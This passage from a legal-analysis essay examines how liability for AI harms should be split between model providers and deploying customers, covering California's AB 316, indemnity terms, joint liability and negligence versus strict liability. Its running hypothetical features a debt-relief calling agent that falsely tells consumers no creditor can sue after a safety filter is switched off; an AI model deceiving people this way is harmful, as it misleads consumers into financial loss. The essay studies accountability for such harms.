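On these descriptions, OpenAI's contract may restrict the customer less than Anthropic's did but involve OpenAI more closely in the deployment. How closely depends largely on what "in the loop" means. If the researchers only study failures and improve the filters, they are maintaining a product, though for a single customer. If one of them had to approve a list of targets before the military could act on it, OpenAI would be taking part in the operation. According to the statement, the researchers will help improve the systems over time, which suggests the first reading but does not rule out a larger role.

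Anthropic also had some involvement in the military's use of its models. Amodei listed operational planning and cyber operations among those uses, and offered continued support from Anthropic's engineers while the Department replaced the models. Government immunity, and the protection that courts sometimes extend to military contractors, would make it hard to sue either company over its role. The comparison is more useful for civilian contracts, where a bank or hospital might ask for the same combination of broad permission and close technical supervision.

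### California's AB 316

Under California's AB 316, in force since January 1, 2026, a company that developed, modified or used an AI system may not defend itself in a lawsuit by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The rule applies to both the provider and the customer, even when the model did something nobody asked for.

A company might have tried the argument because agency law sometimes lets an employer avoid vicarious liability by proving that an employee had abandoned the job for their own purposes. For example, an employer may avoid liability if a delivery driver crashes on a private trip to another city. A provider might have described a misaligned model in the same way. But a model, unlike the driver, cannot be sued, so the injured person could have had nobody to claim from.

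Under AB 316, a defendant can still argue that its system did not cause the harm, that it could not have foreseen the harm, or that someone else was at fault, so the provider and the customer can each blame the other. The law does not create a new claim or make anyone automatically liable.

The banned defence is very similar to the permitted ones. A provider may not argue that its model decided by itself to lie, but it may argue that no reasonable company would have expected that lie. Lawyers will surely try to turn the first argument into the second. This has a drawback for the provider, because it makes its own test results and the published research on model failures relevant to the case.

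### Control over the debt-relief agent

In the access-only version, the provider is not the debt-relief company's principal. The provider holds the four general powers, but the company runs its own business for its own profit. If the provider were paid for each sign-up, it would gain a larger stake in the calls but no right to direct them.

The company also does not make the provider its agent by using a general model. That changes if the provider chooses who receives the calls, because the company has then delegated a decision it would otherwise make itself, much as Workday's customers allegedly did. The company could be liable for the provider's choices, and the provider would remain liable for any law it broke itself. *Mobley* would not establish that the provider broke telemarketing law, which has no equivalent of the definition that counts an employer's agent as an employer. The consumers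 would still have to show that the provider initiated the calls.

Suppose the provider's standard filter stops the agent from giving assurances about lawsuits. The company complains that the filter keeps cutting off its calls, so the provider turns it off for this customer, and the agent starts telling people that no creditor can sue. The provider has used its control to make one deployment less safe, as Walmart did when it supplied the forklift without a proper chain. If the provider had left the filter on and only failed to suspend the account after a few false assurances got through, it would be closer to the transport department in the crane case.

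Under the franchisor approach, a provider that controlled only the filter would not be liable for the unchecked contact list, because the filter has nothing to do with the unwanted calls. Even for the false promises, consumers who lost money would need a court to recognise a wider duty of care, as one did for Accenture, because the rule on retained control traditionally covers physical harm.

Vicarious liability is simpler when a provider's engineer builds the calling system and carelessly omits the do-not-call check. The provider, as the engineer's employer, is ordinarily liable for the omission if the omission was itself a legal wrong to the consumers. Nobody has to prove that the company was the provider's agent.

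The provider might argue that it had lent the engineer to the company, so the company should count as the employer. Courts usually ask who had the right to direct the work. If the company's managers set a sign-up target while the provider's supervisors reviewed the design, the engineer was still working for the provider. That could change if the company's managers directed the work every day and had told the engineer to leave the check out.

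If the consumers sued in California over the false promises, AB 316 would stop both the company and the provider from arguing that the agent had invented the promises by itself. The company could still blame the provider for turning off the filter, and the provider could respond that the company had asked it to.

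## Whether closer involvement should bring more responsibility

Most of the legal tests so far put a provider in a weaker position the more it does for a customer. A general argument supports that pattern:

1. The cost of a harm should fall on whoever could have foreseen and prevented it most cheaply.
2. A provider that gets closer to a deployment learns more about its dangers and gains more power to prevent them.
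3. A provider's responsibility should therefore rise with its involvement.

### The least-cost avoider

Economists use the term "least-cost avoider" for the party that could have prevented a harm most cheaply. A company that can prevent a $1 million harm for $10,000 will normally do so if it would otherwise have to pay for the harm. Legislators don't need to know what the precaution is, because liability gives the company a reason to find it.

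Sharkey (2024), in *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, thinks courts have already begun to reason this way. One of her examples is a Florida decision that treated Lyft's app as a product, partly because Lyft was best placed to control the risk. Another is *Air & Liquid Systems v. DeVries*, in which a company sold turbines without asbestos and someone else added parts that contained it. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the turbine manufacturer could still have a duty to warn the workers, since it would often know more than the parts maker about the dangers of the finished machine. A company can therefore be the least-cost avoider of a danger that another company introduced.

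The principle works best when one party could have prevented the harm alone. In the debt-relief case, the provider may be able to prevent the false promises more cheaply than the company can. But the company can also catch them by listening to calls, and it would have less reason to listen if the provider always paid for the harm.

Involvement usually brings knowledge and power, but not always. An engineer who spends four months improving the agent's pronunciation may learn nothing about its contact list. A provider can also have considerable power over customers it has never met. If its model tends to invent legal assurances, the provider is the least-cost avoider of that fault for all of them.

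Even where involvement does bring knowledge and power, it doesn't quite follow that closer involvement should bring more responsibility. The least-cost avoider is whoever could have prevented the harm easily, even if they never tried. A provider that knew of a danger, could have fixed it in an afternoon and declined is as good a candidate as one that sent an engineer who missed it. A rule based only on involvement would let the provider that declined escape responsibility.

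### A reward for keeping away

Such a rule also affects how closely providers choose to be involved. In a hypothetical case, a customer's deployment has a 4% chance of causing a $10 million harm if the customer builds it alone, and a 1% chance if the provider's safety engineers help. Their help costs the provider $100,000, which nobody reimburses for now.

The expected cost, meaning the average over many such deployments, is:

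Without help: 4% × $10 million = $400,000

With help: $100,000 + (1% × $10 million) = $200,000

The help is worth giving because it lowers the total cost from $400,000 to $200,000. But if the law made the provider liable only when it helped, the provider would spend $100,000 on helping and expect to pay another $100,000 in damages, whereas staying away would cost it nothing. It would therefore stay away, and the customer or the people harmed would bear the $400,000.

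Now suppose the law holds anyone who fails to take reasonable care liable, whether or not they were involved. Helping costs $100,000 and prevents $300,000 of expected harm, so a reasonable provider would help. A provider that helps with care would spend $100,000 and owe nothing for the remaining risk, while one that stays away can expect to pay $400,000.

| Who is liable | Provider's cost if it helps | Provider's cost if it stays away | Provider's choice | Total expected cost |
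|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only a provider that helps | $200,000 | $0 | Stay away | $400,000 |
| Anyone who omits reasonable care | $100,000 | $400,000 | Help | $200,000 |

A court might make a provider that stays out of the deployment pay only for the harm its help would have prevented. The provider would then expect to pay $300,000 if it stayed out, and it would still choose to help.

Limiting helpers' liability to careless help doesn't solve the problem, because a careful helper would avoid paying damages but still spend $100,000, while staying away would cost nothing.

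The broader rule also has a problem, because a provider may not know which customers need help. Suppose only one customer in 100 runs this risk, and checking each customer costs $5,000. Reasonable care would not require the provider to spend $600,000 ($500,000 on checks and $100,000 on help) to prevent $300,000 of expected harm.

A provider whose engineer already works in the customer's office doesn't have to search for problems with the deployment. The best reason to expect more care from a closely involved provider seems to be that it can take care with less effort.

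The way a provider releases its model can raise a problem similar to the monitoring dilemma. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), compares publishing a model's weights with offering access through an interface. If a criminal uses a published model in a cyberattack, the victims may be unable to prove which model it was, whereas a provider that offers access through an interface can keep records. The need to prove causation therefore favours publishing the weights, which is the riskier kind of release. Ramakrishnan thinks negligence law partly corrects this, since a jury could find it careless to choose the riskier release without a good reason.

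Fear of liability has not kept providers away from customers. OpenAI and Anthropic both moved into deployment work in 2026, presumably because it pays. A rule that penalises involvement is more likely to discourage unpaid help, such as checking a small customer's prompt for false claims.

### What the contracts provide

One reply is that the customer can pay the provider to help. In the invented case, a customer working alone faces an expected bill of $400,000. If helping would shift the whole liability to the provider, the customer should be willing to pay up to $400,000 for the help, and the provider needs only $200,000 to cover its costs. Both gain at any price in between, so they can get around a bad rule, provided that the customer would otherwise expect to pay for the harm in full.

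The providers' standard terms leave most of this risk with the customer. OpenAI's *Service terms*, updated on November 13, 2026, offer an indemnity that covers a customer's legal costs and damages when someone claims the model's output infringes their intellectual property. A customer loses the indemnity by ignoring OpenAI's safety features, altering the output, or fine-tuning on files it had no right to use. The indemnity doesn't cover synthetic voices made from text prompts. For agentic features, the customer is responsible for what the agent does and must give it suitable limits and oversight.

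The main agreement that OpenAI published in May 2025 makes the customer solely responsible for using the output and judging its accuracy. The customer must also indemnify OpenAI against third-party claims related to the customer's applications. Each side's total liability is capped at what the customer paid OpenAI in the previous twelve months, but the cap doesn't apply to indemnities, gross negligence or wilful misconduct. A newer version took effect in January 2026. It kept the twelve-month cap, according to *OpenAI Business Terms* by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms.

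The contract terms favor OpenAI. Suppose the debt-relief company paid OpenAI $200,000 last year, and misled consumers win $5 million. If the company has to pay them, it can normally recover at most $200,000 from OpenAI, and only by proving a breach of contract. But if OpenAI has to pay them, the company may have to reimburse the full $5 million. OpenAI might recover less, because many courts won't apply an indemnity to a party's own negligence unless the wording clearly covers it.

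Anthropic's standard terms are broadly similar. ConductAtlas' *Limitation of Liability Cap* describes a twelve-month cap and a bar on claims for indirect losses such as lost profits. ConductAtlas' *IP Indemnification by Anthropic* says Anthropic also defends customers against intellectual property suits over authorised use. Mondaq's *Anthropic Joins the Party Offers Copyright Shield to Enterprise AI Customers* notes that Google also offers intellectual property protection for AI output. An intellectual property indemnity from any of the three providers would not help the debt-relief company, because its consumers complain about unwanted calls and false promises.

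Standard terms suit a provider that sells access, but when a supplier builds the system, customers with bargaining power ask it to take on more responsibility. Morgan Lewis' *AI Deliverables and Liability* (September 2026), a law firm's advice on such contracts, recommends dividing the risk by control. The supplier would be responsible for producing work that meets the specification, using approved models and proper tests. The customer would be responsible for its own data, for later changes, and for acting on the result without a review it had agreed to carry out. For example, the supplier would pay if AI-written code contained a security flaw on delivery, but the customer would pay if it had modified the code without testing it again.

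A contract that makes each party responsible for what it controls follows the least-cost-avoider principle, and is fairer than one that makes the customer responsible for everything. But it works only if the parties can tell afterwards who controlled what, which is harder when the provider has an engineer embedded with the customer.

### Outsiders and customers who cannot pay

The consumers did not sign any of these contracts, so a clause making the debt-relief company "solely responsible" affects which company ultimately pays, but not the consumers' claims.

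That arrangement fails when the customer runs out of money. Suppose consumers lose $5 million and the debt-relief company has $1 million left. If only the company is liable, they recover $1 million. If the provider is liable too, they can also collect from it, but the provider can recover at most $1 million from the company under the indemnity.

The bargain over safety help also fails when the customer has too little money to pay for the harm. In the hypothetical $10 million case, a customer with only $1 million to lose faces an expected loss of 4% × $1 million, or $40,000. It won't pay $100,000 for help, let alone $200,000, even though the help would prevent far more harm than it costs. The consumers who would gain most from the deal have no part in negotiating it.

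Dean Ball, who writes the newsletter Hyperdimensional, would nonetheless give contracts a larger role. In *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part I)*, he notes that contracts long decided most questions of liability. In *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, he imagines AI systems negotiating the terms for each commercial use of an AI agent. A provider might accept much more of the risk for a florist than for a hospital. The contracts could include compensation for people outside them, and lawmakers could set minimum terms. In return, participating AI companies would get a shield against tort claims (claims for wrongs such as negligence, which don't depend on a contract).

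The proposal is attractive because the price of a contract would reflect the danger of the particular use, and a customer would know in advance what it could recover. Ball acknowledges that such contracts would probably not cover catastrophic risks on their own.

A reader's comment beneath the essay points out the main weakness, that the hard cases involve a careless developer and an injured person who have no contract with each other. Compensation terms could help that person, but the two companies would be bargaining over someone else's losses, and both would save money by setting the amount low. American law used to let people sue only whoever sold them a product, until a 1916 case about a Buick with a defective wheel allowed claims against the manufacturer as well. A shield against tort claims would partly reverse that change. It would be acceptable only if the minimum terms gave outsiders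 roughly what a court would have awarded them and insurance backed the payments.

Another answer is joint liability, under which an injured person can recover the whole loss from any responsible party, and the party that pays can then claim contribution from the others according to their shares. If a court put 70% of the $5 million loss on the debt-relief company and 30% on the provider, the provider could have to pay the full $5 million and then claim $3.5 million from the company.

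| Rule | Provider bears | Company pays | Consumers recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each pays only its own share | $1.5 million | $1 million of its $3.5 million | $2.5 million |
| Joint liability with contribution | $4 million | $1 million | $5 million |

Under joint liability, the provider bears 80% of the loss although it carries only 30% of the blame. That is hard on the provider, but someone has to cover the $2.5 million the company can't pay. Unlike the consumers, the provider could have checked the company's finances, required it to carry insurance or turned it away.

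Joint liability makes it risky for a provider to help small and badly funded customers, who probably need help most. A provider with 5% of the blame could have to pay nearly all the damages if the customer cannot. Some American states reduce this problem by imposing joint liability only on defendants whose share of the blame passes a threshold. This would protect a provider that gave a little advice, but not one that designed most of the system.

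American product liability law already applies to every business in the chain that sells a defective product. Ramakrishnan shows how this could go too far with AI. A hobbyist who downloads a free model and puts it in an app might become liable for the model's defects alongside its developer, despite having no practical way to find them.

### Carelessness, defects and strict liability

Ramakrishnan would base the liability of general-purpose model developers on negligence, whether or not they took part in a customer's deployment. A developer would owe a duty of reasonable care when it trains, stores, publishes or customises a model. This avoids rewarding providers for staying uninvolved, though how closely a provider worked with a customer would still be evidence of what it knew and could have done.

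The duty has limits. In one of Ramakrishnan's examples, a university takes a copy of a model's weights under a commercial agreement and carelessly fine-tunes it to diagnose rare diseases, and a patient gets a wrong diagnosis. The university may be liable, but Ramakrishnan doubts that any court would blame the original developer unless the developer had reason to expect carelessness. Holding developers liable in such cases might stop them from supplying hospitals and universities at all. That conclusion would surely change if one of the developer's engineers had chosen the training cases.

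The debt-relief consumers would also face the usual bar on negligence claims for purely financial loss. Ramakrishnan gives the example of an AI sales agent that defrauds a consumer. He thinks courts could avoid the bar by recognising a duty to take care not to release an agent whose behaviour would be a crime or an intentional wrong if a person did it. He would also let a plaintiff reach a jury by showing that the model had plainly malfunctioned, without other evidence of carelessness. That would help because few consumers could afford an expert to explain how a developer should have tested its model.

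These changes would help the consumers considerably, but the malfunction rule works less well with two defendants. If the agent invents a promise after being fine-tuned on the company's sales calls, the malfunction suggests that somebody was careless but doesn't show who, so a court would still need the fine-tuning records.

Sharkey would base liability on the product rather than the developer's conduct. She argues that a model sold to millions of people resembles the mass-produced goods that courts developed product liability for, because one fault can harm people everywhere. Lawsuits would also force companies to keep gathering information about risks after a release. This approach is demanding for a provider that sells only access, since the provider can be liable for a defective model no matter how little it had to do with the customer.

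Under this approach, though, a closely involved provider might reduce its exposure to product liability by doing more for the customer. Courts have tended to treat off-the-shelf software as a product and tailor-made software as a service. Sharkey suggests that an agent fine-tuned on one law firm's past work may look more like a service than ChatGPT does. Yet the same tailoring can count as participation in the design under the component rule. Sharkey would prefer to drop the distinction between products and services and ask who could have avoided the harm most cheaply, which would at least remove this advantage of tailoring.

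Strict liability goes further because it makes a party pay for damage even if it took every reasonable precaution. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil compares frontier AI to blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger, which are both subject to strict liability. AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024) describes a related proposal to let people sue over disasters that were "nearly catastrophic".

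American courts reserve this treatment for "abnormally dangerous" activities, which must be uncommon and remain highly dangerous even when people take reasonable care. Weil thinks training frontier models is clearly uncommon, but accepts that whether it is highly dangerous will be more contested.

Strict liability would also remove a provider's incentive to stay uninvolved. In the hypothetical $10 million case, a provider that was liable either way would pay $200,000 if it helped and $400,000 if it did not, so it would help. However, selling debt relief by telephone is not plausibly an abnormally dangerous activity, so Weil's rule would leave most ordinary deployments to other law.

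Weil and Ramakrishnan disagree about whether negligence law can deal with the gravest risks. Weil argues that a court looks for a precaution the developer should have taken, and that there may be none if a model develops a dangerous behaviour nobody could predict. Ramakrishnan answers that releasing the model despite that risk can be careless. The Pennsylvania Supreme Court reasoned similarly in a 2014 case, holding that a drug company can be negligent by selling a drug too harmful for anyone to use. Ramakrishnan's answer is good, but a jury would have to judge whether the model should have been released at all.

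Ramakrishnan adds that strict liability works badly when a harm is larger than the developer's assets. He imagines a developer worth $5 billion whose model could cause $200 billion of damage. It can choose among three levels of safeguards, and since it cannot lose more than it has, its own expected costs under strict liability are roughly:

| Safeguards | Cost | Chance of disaster | Developer's expected loss | Developer's total |
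|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $50 million | $60 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $25 million | $75 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $5 million | $205 million |

Under strict liability, the developer would choose the basic safeguards, although moving from advanced to comprehensive ones would prevent $800 million of expected damage for another $150 million. A negligence rule might do better if a court accepted the advanced safeguards as reasonable care, because the developer could then avoid liability by spending $50 million, which is less than the $60 million it would otherwise expect to pay. But if the court required the comprehensive safeguards, as it arguably should, the developer would still save money by choosing the basic ones and risking bankruptcy. On these figures, negligence improves on strict liability only if the court requires less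 than it should. Ramakrishnan concludes that no liability rule is enough for such risks and that regulators must act before the harm occurs.

### Safety help and commercial help

The law could treat help that makes a deployment safer more leniently than help with sales, because the worry that responsibility will make providers keep their distance is mainly about safety help. The law already gives similar protection to online services that voluntarily police their users. Hyperdimensional considers a safe harbour for AI companies that follow best practices set by the industry or a standards body. A company could use other methods but would then rely on its insurance. A reader of the essay warned that American carmakers already complain that they follow detailed safety standards to sell cars in Europe and still get sued at home.

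A narrower protection might be that a provider doesn't become a participant just by making a deployment safer. This would remove one reason to stay away but wouldn't give the provider a reason to help. In the invented case, a provider that helps would still spend $100,000 that an absent provider keeps, even if the helper were fully protected. Protection would therefore need to be combined with a duty of care or payment from the customer.

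An exemption for safety work shouldn't cover work that makes matters worse, as when a provider switches off a clinic's own alerts and then misses a dangerous call. A provider would also be tempted to describe everything it does as safety work.

The hardest case is an engineer who works both to prevent harm and to increase sign-ups. The debt-relief company's engineer might instruct the agent never to discuss lawsuits, then rewrite the opening to keep people on the line. A court could protect the first change without protecting the second, because they are separate. But the engineer might also shorten the explanation of the programme because consumers find it confusing and hang up. That single change may both prevent misunderstandings and increase sign-ups, and the engineer may sincerely have wanted both.

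A test of motive would settle little about Wednesday's change, but its effects are measurable. If false promises fell from 8% of simulated calls to 3%, the change made the calls more truthful, regardless of its effect on sales. The protection should then cover claims that the change made the provider responsible for the remaining false promises. It shouldn't cover a claim that the agent phoned people on the do-not-call list, because the change did nothing to prevent those calls.

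Protecting particular changes that reduce risk is better than protecting an engineer or a whole project. Otherwise a provider could use one safety review to avoid responsibility for an aggressive sales campaign. The provider should also have to prove which changes reduced the risk, because it probably has the drafts and test results.

If the engineer notes that the agent sometimes invents legal assurances, a plaintiff can also use that note to prove that the provider knew. American courts generally don't allow repairs made after an accident as proof of earlier negligence, because companies might otherwise be afraid to make repairs. A similar rule could cover the new safeguard, but excluding the note itself would deprive consumers of important evidence.

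Ramakrishnan suggests penalizing developers for ignorance instead. Legislatures could impose extra damages on a developer that harmed someone and had either failed to investigate and disclose the harm or not hired independent evaluators to look for such risks. If that rule extended to deployments, a provider that told its engineer to stop taking notes would owe more in damages than one that found the problem and reported it.
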